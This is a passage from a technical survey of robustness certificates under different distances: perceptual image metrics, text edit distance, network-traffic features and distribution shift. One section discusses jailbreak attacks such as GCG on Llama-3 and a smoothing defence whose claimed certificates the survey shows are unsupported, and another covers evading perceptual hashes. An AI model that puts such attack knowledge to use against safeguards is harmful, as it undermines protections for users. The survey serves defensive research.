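| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

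Perceptual training raised the union accuracy from 12.3% to 32.5%, mostly through better results against spatial and recolouring attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the five attacks produce changes of very different sizes in L_2 and L_∞, so an L_p ball large enough for all of them would be too large to train on. In LPIPS, the changes are similar in size, so one moderate radius covers them all.

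But the same network kept only 2.4% accuracy under the strongest LPIPS attack. Training with a perceptual distance therefore helped against the five narrower threats but did not make the network robust to attacks measured by that distance.

To check whether LPIPS matches human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. The roughly 14,000 answers covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed the change. This is strong evidence that LPIPS is a good measure on average. A certificate needs more than average agreement because it applies to every image in the ball, including any on which LPIPS and people disagree.

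### What a certificate in LPIPS promises

A certificate of LPIPS radius R at an image x covers every image x′ with ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖_2 ≤ R, meaning every image whose activations in one particular network are similar to those of x. The certificate may therefore not cover an image that looks like x but has very different activations, and it may force the classifier to give x the same label as an image that looks different but has similar activations.

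*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) presents the first certificates in LPIPS. The classifier stores several learned points, called prototypes, for each class. It computes φ for a new image and returns the label of the nearest prototype.

Suppose the nearest prototype with the correct label is at distance a, and the nearest one with a different label is at distance b. If the image moves by r, the triangle inequality limits the change in each distance to r. The label cannot change as long as a + r < b − r, so the certified radius is (b − a)/2. With a = 0.8 and b = 1.4, the radius is 0.3. This argument would fail for the squared version of LPIPS, which can violate the triangle inequality.

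Because φ turns LPIPS into ordinary Euclidean distance, a better bound is available. The boundary between two prototypes is a flat surface, and the image's distance from it is

> (b² − a²)/(2D),

where D is the distance between the prototypes. If D = 1.4 in the example, the radius rises to 0.47. Voráček and Hein increased the radius further by using two facts about φ: each rescaled list has a fixed length, and AlexNet's activations are never negative. Much of the ball around φ(x) therefore contains no images at all, and the proof can ignore those parts.

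On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier was right on 80.3% of unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 40.5%. An LPIPS attack reduced its accuracy to 70.3%, so its true robust accuracy is between 40.5% and 70.3%. Laidlaw and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 network had kept only 9.8% accuracy under an LPIPS attack of radius 0.5.

The same classifier is fragile in pixel norms. Under L_∞ attacks, Voráček and Hein measured accuracies of 49% at a radius of 1/255, 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. These results are consistent with the LPIPS certificates because every attack that fooled the classifier on a certified image moved the image further in LPIPS than the certified radius, even though a change of 8/255 is usually hard to see. Robustness in LPIPS can come with some L_∞ robustness, since one of the perceptually trained networks kept 28.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But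 an LPIPS certificate alone does not guarantee robustness to small pixel changes.

### Attacks on perceptual distances

The fragility comes from the network inside the distance. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked several perceptual distances directly, using triplets from the DreamSim dataset. They altered only the reference image, within an L_2 limit, and tried to make the distance pick the variant that people had not chosen. The table shows the percentage of triplets on which each distance still agreed with people. In response, they built a more stable distance, also called LipSim.

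| Distance | No attack | L_2 0.5 | L_2 1 | L_2 2 | L_2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5 | 72.3 | 42.3 | 11.8 | 3.3 |
| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LipSim | 85.6 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 61.8 |

On a 224 × 224-pixel image, an L_2 change of 2 alters each colour value by only about 1.3/255 if the attacker spreads it evenly. With changes of that size, DreamSim gave the wrong answer on more than 99% of triplets, far worse than guessing. It was the most accurate distance on unaltered images but was less stable than DINO, one of its components.

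Another attack, by Ghazanfari and colleagues, needed no triplets. For each of 500 ImageNet photographs, they searched for an L_2 change of at most 1 that moved DreamSim's embedding as far as possible. The average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy rose to about 0.6, although people would see the two as the same. In the paper's examples, photographs of different scenes were no further apart than that.

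A perceptual certificate therefore still depends on the choice of distance. The distance is computed by a network that can itself be attacked, and the guarantee is only as good as that network. An attacker can escape an LPIPS certificate without breaking the proof by finding a change that people overlook but that is large in the distance computed with AlexNet. Mangal, Leino and colleagues warned about this weakness.

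### LipSim and its proven Lipschitz bound

LipSim limits how far small pixel changes can move a perceptual distance. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in L_2 to imitate DreamSim's embeddings, and then tuned it on the human judgements. Every embedding f(x) has length 1, and the distance is again 1 − cos(f(x), f(y)). For vectors of length 1, the cosine is simply the product f(x)·f(y). If the attacker changes x by δ, the distance to y therefore changes by

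> |(f(x + δ) − f(x))·f(y)| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_2 · ‖f(y)‖_2 ≤ ‖δ‖_2.

The last step uses the Lipschitz constant of f and the length of f(y). The distance between an image and its altered copy has a tighter bound of ‖δ‖_2²/2, because this distance equals half the squared distance between their embeddings. An L_2 change of 0.5 can therefore raise it to at most 0.125.

The same reasoning gives certificates for the triplets. If M is the difference between the reference image's distances to the variants x₀ and x₁, the preferred variant cannot change as long as the attacker's L_2 change to the reference is smaller than

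> M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖_2.

The version of LipSim with the strongest certificates agreed with people on 82.89% of unaltered triplets. The share on which it agreed with people and had a certificate was 66.39% at radius 36/255, 44.90% at 72/255 and 23.46% at 108/255. DreamSim agreed with people on 96.16% of unaltered triplets but has no certificate. Training LipSim with a smaller margin raised its agreement on unaltered triplets to 85.58% but more than halved the certified share at 108/255, to 11.18%.

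Like a classifier's certificate, the proof shows that LipSim is stable, not that it is correct. Only the test on human judgements shows that LipSim measures similarity, and only for images like those in the dataset. The proof also uses pixel L_2 to measure δ, the kind of distance that perceptual distances were meant to replace, so the bound is almost uninformative about a one-pixel shift.

### Perceptual hashes

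Online platforms face the same difficulty when they search for copies of known images. A perceptual hash turns an image into a short code, and two images match if their codes are similar enough. Platforms use these matches to catch people who re-upload harmful images that were removed, so an uploader has a reason to alter an image until its code no longer matches.

Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, studied eight hashes based on neural networks. Attackers who knew everything about the system evaded a match in 98.6% of cases on average. The researchers' defence, DualShield, lowered this to 11.8%. Before an image goes online, DualShield adds an invisible change to it that makes later matches more secure. When someone uploads a possible copy, DualShield adds Gaussian noise to both images many times and takes a majority vote on whether they match.

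The vote is a form of randomized smoothing, so its certificate covers an L_2 ball with a radius of about 0.3 in pixel distance. Designers use perceptual hashes because a cropped, resized or recoloured copy can be far from the original in pixel distance. The certificate, however, covers only copies that are very close in that distance. Sun and colleagues state that it does not cover arbitrary edits of this kind, which they tested separately.

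### Projected Displacement

A distance can also come from the classification task instead of human perception. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes Projected Displacement, which measures the threat of a change to an image, meaning how far the change moves the image toward a different correct label. The threat depends on the starting image and on the direction of the change. Projected Displacement is not a metric, because a change δ and its reverse −δ can have different threats.

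The exact version has three steps:

1. Find the unsafe directions at x. A direction u, written as a vector of length 1, is unsafe if moving far enough along it leads to a valid image with a different correct label.
2. For each unsafe direction, find g(x, u), the distance from x at which the correct label first changes. Dividing by g puts all directions on the same scale.
3. Measure how far δ moves the image along each unsafe direction, divide by g(x, u), and take the largest result.

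The threat is therefore

> d(x, δ) = the largest value of max(δ·u, 0)/g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u.

The exact version fits the true labelling because every change that alters the correct label has a threat above 1. Suppose x + δ has a different correct label from x. The direction of δ is then unsafe, and the label first changes at a distance shorter than ‖δ‖_2 in that direction, so the ratio is above 1. The proof assumes that no image lies exactly on the border between two classes. A classifier can therefore be robust up to a threat of 1 without giving wrong answers, which an L_p ball cannot ensure at a useful radius.

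A harmless change can also have a threat above 1. The two-pixel image (0.5, 0.4) has the correct label "left" because its left pixel is brighter. Brightening only the right pixel changes the label after an increase of 0.1. Brightening both pixels by 0.4 moves the image 0.4 in that direction, so its threat is 0.4/0.1 = 4, although the label stays "left". The change to (0.44, 0.46), which does alter the label, has a threat of only 1.2. A threshold of 1 therefore excludes the harmless change along with the one that alters the label.

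The exact version also requires the correct label of every possible image. Anyone who knew that would already have a perfect classifier, the same obstacle as for aligned distances. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore approximate it from training data. They pick 50 representative images from each class and treat the direction from x to each representative x̃ of another class as unsafe. For g, they use half the distance from x to x̃, as if the label always changed halfway. With v = x̃ − x, the approximate threat is

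> the largest value of 2 · max(δ·v, 0)/‖v‖_2² over the representatives of other classes.

By this formula, the threat is at most 1 exactly when none of these representatives is closer to x + δ in L_2 distance than x is. The approximation needs no neural network, so it avoids the attacks on DreamSim, but it again relies on Euclidean distance between pixels.

It also loses the guarantee about the true labelling. The label may change before the halfway point, or in a direction with no representative. Suppose the only stored image with the label "right" is (0.1, 0.9). The change from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.44, 0.46) then has a threat of 0.26, and brightening both pixels by 0.4 has a threat of 0.20. A threshold of 1 now allows both, so a classifier robust up to this threshold must mislabel (0.44, 0.46).

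Muthukumar and colleagues demonstrated the approximation on an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip, which they altered in four ways. Each alteration had an L_∞ size of 240/255.

| Change | Approximate threat | Does the correct label change? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour saturation | 0.38 | No |
| Gaussian noise | 0.82 | No |
| Motion blur | 1.30 | No |
| Change to another class | 3.16 | Yes |

L_∞ cannot distinguish these changes, whereas Projected Displacement ranks them sensibly. A threshold of 1 would still exclude the motion blur, and a threshold chosen for this photograph might not suit others.

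They also compared average threats for 30 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, each on 5,000 photographs. Projected Displacement and DreamSim both separated most corruptions from label-changing differences, but L_∞ did not. The label-changing differences came from replacing one photograph with another from a different class. Such replacements are easier to detect than small edits that change the label, like the hand-made changes to MNIST digits, so the test doesn't show whether the approximation would catch small edits.

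A user can add information about the task. One variant counts only changes to the pixels of the main object. In the paper's example, this lowers the threat of corrupting the background from 1.4 to 0 and raises the threat of corrupting the object from 0.68 to 1.78. Another variant gives a higher threat to changes that lead toward a similar class, such as another breed of dog. It therefore requires less stability between similar classes than between dissimilar ones, such as a dog and a fire engine.

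Muthukumar and colleagues then tested six robust ImageNet networks with L_∞ attacks of radius 16/255, first with no other limit and then with a limit on Projected Displacement as well. The added limit raised every network's accuracy, as expected when the attacker has fewer options, but it also changed the ranking. XCiT-L12 came last without the added limit, with 4% accuracy against 5% for ViT-S-ConvStem, but with it XCiT-L12 had 17% and ViT-S-ConvStem 13%. They generated the attacks for L_∞ and then moved them inside the new limit, so an attack designed for Projected Displacement might lower these accuracies.

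## Distances for text, network traffic and hidden representations

Pixels are numbers, so subtracting one image from another gives a change whose size a norm can measure. Sentences are sequences of symbols that vary in length and can't be subtracted this way, so anyone certifying a text classifier must first choose a distance.

*Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with "I am happy" and "I am sad", which differ by one word. They have the same correct label if the task is to identify sentence structure, but opposite labels if the task is to identify sentiment. A useful distance for text therefore has to depend on the task.

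### Three distances on one sentence

Suppose the task is to classify the sentiment of "I am now happy". One way to measure the distance between this sentence and an altered version is to count the words that change. Another is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, a metric that counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The distances in the table don't count changes in capitalization.

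| Changed sentence | Words changed | Character edits | Same sentiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am not happy | 1 | 1 | No |
| I am now hapy | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| I am now unhappy | 1 | 2 | No |
| I'm now happy | Different word count | 2 | Yes |
| I am now sad | 1 | 4 | No |
| I am now glad | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Now I am happy | 3 | 8 | Yes |

Neither count separates harmless changes from harmful ones. Turning "happy" into "glad" takes more character edits than turning it into "sad", and one wrong letter turns "now" into "not".

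The third option is embedding distance. An embedding is a vector that represents a word, and the distance between two words is usually the Euclidean distance between their vectors. "Glad" can therefore be close to "happy" although the spellings differ. But common embeddings such as GloVe are based on which words occur near each other, and opposites often occur in similar sentences, so "happy" and "sad" can also have similar vectors.

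### Word-substitution sets

Many text certificates use embedding distance to define which word replacements an attacker may make. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) allows the attacker to replace each word with any of its eight nearest neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in GloVe. The attacker may replace every word at once, so a sentence of N words has up to 9^N versions, or 6,561 for the four-word example.

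This set resembles an L_∞ ball, with words in place of pixels, because each word has its own limit and there is no limit on the total change. It isn't exactly a ball in any metric, since "glad" could be among the eight nearest neighbours of "happy" without "happy" being among those of "glad". The set also leaves out contractions, deletions and insertions, because the number of words must stay the same.

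Bouri and colleagues use limits on a network's first and second derivatives to bound how far its outputs can move when the embeddings change. In principle, such a bound can certify a sentence. However, the "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% that they report for a dataset of questions and answers is the share of 1,000 correctly classified texts on which one particular attack failed, so it is not a certified accuracy. Because the network classified only 63.3% of unaltered test texts correctly, the figure corresponds to about 57% of all texts. The attack also took its replacement words from a source other than the GloVe neighbourhoods that define the threat model.

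### Certifying a number of edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) certifies against character edits with a single run of the network. Interval bounds are poorly suited to this task because they need inputs of a fixed length, which rules out insertions and deletions. Even for replacements alone, any character could change, so the intervals have to cover every character at every position and therefore include every text of that length.

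The LipsLev method uses a Lipschitz constant instead. Edit distance compares texts, but a network's hidden layers produce sequences of vectors. LipsLev therefore measures distances between these sequences with the ERP distance, which extends edit distance to vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its L_p norm to the distance, and replacing one vector with another adds the L_p norm of their difference.

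For a network with one convolutional layer, the argument has three steps:

1. One character edit changes the sequence of embeddings by at most M(E) in ERP distance. M(E) is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
2. The convolution stretches ERP distance by at most M(K), the sum of the norms of its weight matrices. The ReLU units and the final sum over positions do not stretch it further.
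3. The score gap between labels y and j changes by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖_r times this amount, where w_y and w_j are the labels' weights and 1/p + 1/r = 1.

One edit can therefore change the gap by at most

> G = ‖w_y − w_j‖_r · M(K) · M(E).

The certified number of edits is the gap divided by G, rounded down. If the gap is 1.0 and G is 0.4, the certificate covers two edits. During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1.

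Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this on four tasks. The table gives percentages for the value of p that certified the most texts at one edit. They found the exact result for one edit by trying every possible edit, up to 85,686 per text on AG-News. This would have taken too long for two edits, so the last column shows accuracy under an attack, an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

| Task | Unaltered | Exact, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Attacked, 2 edits |
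|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News: topic of a news item | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
| SST-2: sentiment of a sentence | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| Fake-News: unreliable articles | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| IMDB: sentiment of a film review | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 | 59.8 |

The Fake-News row covers only 50 texts. On 1,000 texts, LipsLev certified 88.9% at one edit and 4.3% at ten. It was about 900 to 165,000 times faster than trying every edit or using interval bounds, depending on the task and p.

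Every certificate in the table uses edit distance, but the norm used inside the network can also affect how many texts are certified, even though it doesn't appear in the final guarantee. On IMDB, LipsLev certified 31.4% of texts at one edit with p = ∞, 28.7% with p = 1 and 8.7% with p = 2. On AG-News, p = 2 was best.

Obtaining the certificates reduces accuracy. In a separate comparison on SST-2, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% accuracy on unaltered sentences but no certificates, while LipsLev gave 63% to 67% accuracy and certified 7% to 11%. The highest certified accuracy in that comparison, 55.7%, came from a network that gave nearly every sentence the same label, which is close to the useless classifier that Cullen and colleagues warned about.

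Longer texts were easier to certify. Certified AG-News texts averaged 259 characters, while uncertified ones averaged 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The network also adds up evidence over all positions, so a longer text can have a larger score gap while the bound on one edit's effect stays the same.

LipsLev does not cover transformers. Attention has no Lipschitz constant, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues also point to the obstacle of tokenizers, which group characters into tokens before the network processes them. A method for transformers would have to bound how much one character edit can change the tokens.

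### What a one- or two-edit ball contains

A two-edit certificate for "I am now happy" covers the typo "hapy" and the contraction "I'm", but not "I am now glad" or "Now I am happy", and most paraphrases are much further away. It also covers "I am not happy" and "I am now unhappy". A sentiment classifier with this certificate must label both as happy, which makes them invariance examples in the sense of Tramèr and colleagues. Even a radius of one edit, the smallest possible, is too large for this sentence because it includes "I am not happy".

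The same edit-distance ball is less of a problem for AG-News, because changing "now" to "not" rarely changes the topic of a news item. Sun and colleagues' example therefore suggests that edit distance suits topic classification better than sentiment classification.

### Certificates for larger language models

Randomized smoothing can certify text without a Lipschitz constant if it deletes symbols instead of adding Gaussian noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses such a certificate, due to Huang and colleagues. The smoothed classifier deletes each symbol with probability p_del, labels many shortened copies and takes a vote. If an attacker replaces r symbols, all of them disappear from a copy with probability p_del^r, and the attack then has no effect on that copy. A label's vote share can therefore change by at most

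> 1 − p_del^r.

Replacements are the worst case, so the bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. With p_del = 0.9 and 95% of the votes, the certificate covers five edits. But the classifier then gets only a tenth of the text, or one or two characters of "I am now happy".

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply a related idea to the eight-billion-parameter language model Llama-3. They want the model to keep refusing harmful requests when an attacker alters the prompt. Their method hides a random part of the user's tokens, leaves the fixed template around them visible, and takes a vote between refusing and complying. The distance is the number of user tokens that differ, a version of L_0 that doesn't depend on meaning, although they call the method "semantic" smoothing.

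They report average certified radii of 14 to 15 tokens when each copy shows 70% of the user's tokens, but their proof does not support these radii. One altered token is visible in 70% of the copies, and in the worst case the model changes its vote on all of them, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify robustness to a single altered token. The theorem states a weaker condition than the one its proof derives. Showing 50% of the tokens gives no certificate either. The method did reduce the success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for harmful strings of tokens, from 84.2% to 1.2%, which is evidence that it works against a known attack but is not a guarantee.

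A valid token certificate would still have the same problem as the two-edit ball. "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a cake?" differ by one word, which is often one token. When it is, a model that answers both requests correctly can't have a one-token certificate at either.

A guarantee for generated text also needs a distance or a rule for the output. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) studies attackers who tamper with the training data rather than the prompt. It explains that a classifier's certificate, applied to the next token, counts any change to that token as a failure, even though an answer can begin with a different word and be just as good. Certifying each token separately also assumes that all earlier tokens stay the same, so if an attacker changes one, the certificates for later tokens no longer hold. The paper therefore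 certifies that the model will not produce a particular harmful output, first for single tokens and then for phrases and conversations.

### Network traffic and what an attacker controls

Distance between texts is supposed to reflect differences in meaning, but in network security it can instead reflect what an attacker is able to change. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (July 2026) certifies language models that read a description of a network connection and decide whether it is an attack. It sorts the features of a connection into three groups. An attacker directly controls the first, which includes packet sizes and destination ports, and can influence the second, which includes average data rates, through sustained behaviour. The remote server or the network determines the third.

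The method adds Gaussian noise only to the directly controllable features. Its certificate covers every change to these features with an L_2 length of at most R, provided that all other features stay the same. In effect, the distance is L_2 on the controllable features and infinite if any other feature changes. In the three datasets, 14 of 25, 25 of 82 and 27 of 83 features are controllable.

The certificate is an L_2 radius, but the attackers in the study have an L_∞ budget, so the radius has to be converted. An L_2 radius of 0.05 guarantees an L_∞ radius of only about 0.010 to 0.013. Covering the attackers' smallest budget, 0.05, takes an L_2 radius between 0.19 and 0.26, depending on the dataset. Certified accuracies are in percent, and the model is LLaMA3-8B or Qwen3-8B.

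| Dataset | Model | L_2 radius 0.05 | Radius covering L_∞ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3 | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3 | 81.7 | 65.0 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3 | 75.6 | 65.5 |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3 | 69.0 | 64.9 |

Conversion is much less damaging here than for photographs because the data has so few coordinates. The factor √d is at most 5.2, compared with 388 for ImageNet. Leaving out the features that the attacker doesn't control also lowers the factor, from 9.1 to 5 on HIKARI-2021.

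Restricting the certificate to the controllable features does not reliably certify more connections. In one of the paper's comparisons, models trained with noise on all features had an average certified accuracy of 70.0% when certified on the controllable features and 72.0% when certified on random sets of the same size. The controllable features are still preferable because a certificate for them describes changes an attacker can make.

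Even with the right features, a certificate's coverage depends on how changes in them are measured. Some features are flags with a value of 0 or 1, so flipping one is a change of length 1, far outside the radii of 0.05 to 0.15 at which the paper mainly reports its results. A real attacker can set a flag directly, and certificates at those radii do not cover that change. The paper nevertheless calls the certificate conservative for flags, because an attacker limited to those radii cannot flip one. RT-IoT2022 also stores the type of service as one of 66 numbered categories, about 0.015 apart. A radius of 0.05 therefore covers a switch to a service up to three places away in the numbering, even though services with nearby numbers are not necessarily similar.

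The requirement that all other features stay the same is also strict. An attacker who sends larger packets may change the average data rate as well, and the certificate doesn't cover the combined change.

### Knowledge continuity

Sun and colleagues avoid choosing a distance between inputs by measuring distances inside the model. They say that their guarantees are independent of the type of input, the norm and the data distribution. Let h(x) be the activations that an input x produces at hidden layer k, and let d_k be a distance between such activations. The k-volatility of a labelled example (x, y) is

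> σ_k(x, y) = the average of |loss(x, y) − loss(x′, y′)| / d_k(h(x), h(x′)),

where the average is over other examples (x′, y′) from the data for which the model gives a different output. Suppose that x has a loss of 0.2 and that there are two other examples. One has a loss of 0.8 at hidden distance 3, and the other a loss of 0.5 at distance 1. The ratios are 0.2 and 0.3, so the volatility is 0.25. A model is ε-knowledge continuous at layer k if its average volatility over the data is below ε.

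This resembles a Lipschitz constant, but it is an average over the data, not a worst case. An attacker can look for an unusual input that contributes almost nothing to the average. Sun and colleagues accept this limitation and describe their guarantee as probabilistic.

Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a set A of examples, such as those on which a model performs well. It considers a random example whose activations are within δ of those of A, and bounds the probability that its loss differs from the losses of other examples by more than η on average. The bound is

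> εδ / (η · (1 − exp[−Ω(δ/B − √log(1/P(A)))²])),

where P(A) is the probability of A, B is an upper limit on the distance between any two activations, and Ω stands for an unspecified constant factor. If B is unlimited and P(A) is close to zero, the bound is simply εδ/η.

### Rescaling a hidden layer

This still depends on the distance, as rescaling a hidden layer shows. If we multiply the output of layer k by a positive number c and have the next layer divide its input by c, the model gives the same output for every input, so its losses are unchanged. But if d_k is Euclidean distance, all distances at layer k become c times as large and every volatility is divided by c. With c = 1,000, the volatility of 0.25 in the example becomes 0.00025, although the model is no more robust.

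Theorem 4.1 passes the test if the radius is rescaled too. The same neighbourhood of inputs then has radius cδ, the limit B becomes cB, and ε becomes ε/c. The product εδ, the ratio δ/B, η and P(A) are unchanged, so the probability bound is the same for the same inputs.

The bound is misleading only if someone keeps δ fixed after rescaling. For example, ε = 0.25, δ = 2 and η = 1 give a bound of 0.5 in the simple case. Rescaling with c = 10 reduces ε to 0.025, so keeping δ = 2 seems to improve the bound to 0.05. But a radius of 2 now covers only inputs that were within 0.2 before. Hidden radii and volatilities are therefore comparable between two networks only if their activations have comparable scales.

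Rescaling a single hidden unit changes distances in a way that adjusting δ cannot correct. In a ReLU network, multiplying one unit's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the model's output unchanged. Suppose one input has activations (1, 1) and two others have (2, 1) and (1, 2), so both are at distance 1 from it. Multiplying the second unit's output by 10 changes these distances to 1 and 10. No new δ gives the old neighbourhood, just as no new ε made up for changing the unit of one column in a bank's table.

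Sun and colleagues acknowledge that if every pair of different inputs is the same distance c apart, the volatility approaches zero as c grows, whatever the model does. They call such distances unreasonable because they make robustness trivial.

Volatility can still be useful in training. Sun and colleagues added it to the loss as a penalty when training three older language models, then tested them on IMDB reviews with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. Accuracy under attack rose from 47.9% to 75.1% for BERT, from 63.9% to 87.8% for GPT-2 and from 53.9% to 89.3% for T5. Rescaling activations can't explain these gains, because it would leave the models' answers unchanged. But these results cover only one attack and do not test the theorem.

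The theorem is independent of the metric in that its proof works for many types of input and many hidden distances. The values of ε, δ and B, and the inputs that count as close, still depend on the layer and the distance used there. The theorem also doesn't determine how far changing "now" to "not" moves the activations. To guarantee anything about changes to the input, Sun and colleagues assume a distance between inputs and a Lipschitz constant for each layer up to layer k. For a transformer that reads text, this again requires choosing an input distance and dealing with attention's missing Lipschitz constant.

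## Distribution-shift bounds under different distances

A distribution-shift bound limits a model's average loss on data from any distribution Q within a stated distance of the original distribution P, whereas a robustness certificate covers one input at a time. The choice of distance can matter even more for these bounds than the choice of L_p norm does for certificates, because L_p norms are within a constant factor of each other and the most common distances between distributions are not.

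### Four ways to compare distributions

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no values in common. It also equals the smallest share of P's probability mass that has to move to turn P into Q, regardless of how far it moves.

An f-divergence compares P and Q through the ratio of their densities p and q. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, define it as

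> D_f(Q‖P) = the average over P of f(q(x)/p(x)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the KL divergence, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. KL(Q‖P) is infinite if Q gives positive probability to values that P never produces.

The Wasserstein distance W_1 is the smallest average distance that mass has to travel to turn P into Q. It depends on a ground metric d(x, x′), which defines the distance from x to x′.

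Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions P and Q using a kernel k(x, x′), which scores how similar two points are. A common kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2h²)), where the width h determines how far apart two points can be and still count as similar. The squared MMD is the average similarity of two points from P, plus the average similarity of two points from Q, minus twice the average similarity of a point from P and a point from Q.

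### Two bounds on the change in loss

Both bounds use a coupling, which pairs each point x drawn from P with a point x′ drawn from Q. For any coupling, the change in average loss from P to Q equals the average of ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x) over the pairs.

Suppose that the loss ℓ has a Lipschitz constant L under the ground cost d. Each difference is then at most L · d(x, x′), so the change in average loss is at most L times the average distance between partners. For the cheapest pairing, that average distance is W_1, so

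> |E_Q ℓ − E_P ℓ| ≤ L · W_1(P, Q).

Now drop that assumption and suppose only that ℓ always lies between a and b. The difference is zero for a pair with x = x′ and at most b − a for any other pair. Total variation is the smallest possible share of pairs with x ≠ x′, so

> |E_Q ℓ − E_P ℓ| ≤ (b − a) · TV(P, Q).

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) writes total variation as a transport cost of this kind, with a ground cost of 0 if a point stays put and 1 if it moves any distance. The two bounds therefore have the same proof with different ground costs. A bound in KL divergence follows from the total variation bound by Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2).

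The Lipschitz bound does not apply directly to a classifier's error rate, because the 0-1 loss jumps at the decision boundary and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. A tiny shift could move every input across the boundary. The total-variation bound does apply, because it does not require a smooth loss.

### Two shifts that swap order

One example distribution puts 1% of its probability on each of 100 points spaced 1 apart on a line. A "drift" moves every point by 0.01, while a "jump" moves 1% of the mass at each point by 100.

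| Shift | W_1 | Total variation | KL(new‖old) | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: everything moves by 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Jump: 1% of the mass moves by 100 | 1 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.01 |

The drift is 100 times smaller than the jump in W_1 and 100 times larger in total variation. For a loss between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1, the Lipschitz bound limits the effect of the drift to 0.01, while the total-variation bound is 1, which is no limit. For the jump, the total-variation bound is 0.01 and the Lipschitz bound is 1. The Lipschitz bound therefore suits a sensor that slowly loses its calibration, and the total-variation bound suits a dataset in which a few records are badly wrong.

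KL divergence gives no bound for the drift. For the jump, it gives a bound only in the direction from old to new, where the divergence is 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, the loss can then change by at most 0.07.

The kernel's width determines which shift has the larger MMD. In the simplest case, with all the data at a single point, a width of 1 gives 0.010 for the drift and 0.014 for the jump. A width of 0.001 gives 1.41 and 0.014, so the drift is larger, as it is under total variation. A width of 1,000 gives 0.00001 and 0.001, so the jump is larger, as it is under W_1.

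If no two points are more than D apart, W_1 is at most D times total variation, so a guarantee for a Wasserstein ball of radius R also covers a total-variation ball of radius R/D. For CIFAR-10 images under L_2, D is 55.4, so a Wasserstein radius of 0.5 covers a total-variation radius of only 0.009. The reverse conversion fails because even a tiny Wasserstein ball can contain distributions at total variation 1.

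### Training for the worst distribution in a ball

Distributionally robust optimization chooses the model whose worst average loss over a ball of distributions is lowest:

> minimize over models θ: the largest E_Q ℓ(θ, x) over all Q within distance ρ of P.

In practice, P is usually the training data. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to controllers for systems such as robots. At each step, an imagined opponent picks the distribution of the disturbances from a Wasserstein ball. Whatever the opponent picks, the controller must keep the system in a safe region for the whole run with at least a required probability.

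A ball contains infinitely many distributions, but for a Wasserstein ball the search for the worst one reduces to choosing a single number. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure*, state the result as

> worst average loss = the minimum over μ ≥ 0 of μρ + the average over data points z of max_x [ℓ(x) − μ · c(x, z)],

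where c is the ground cost. The number μ acts as a price per unit of transport. At that price, an adversary moves each data point z to wherever the loss minus the transport bill is highest.

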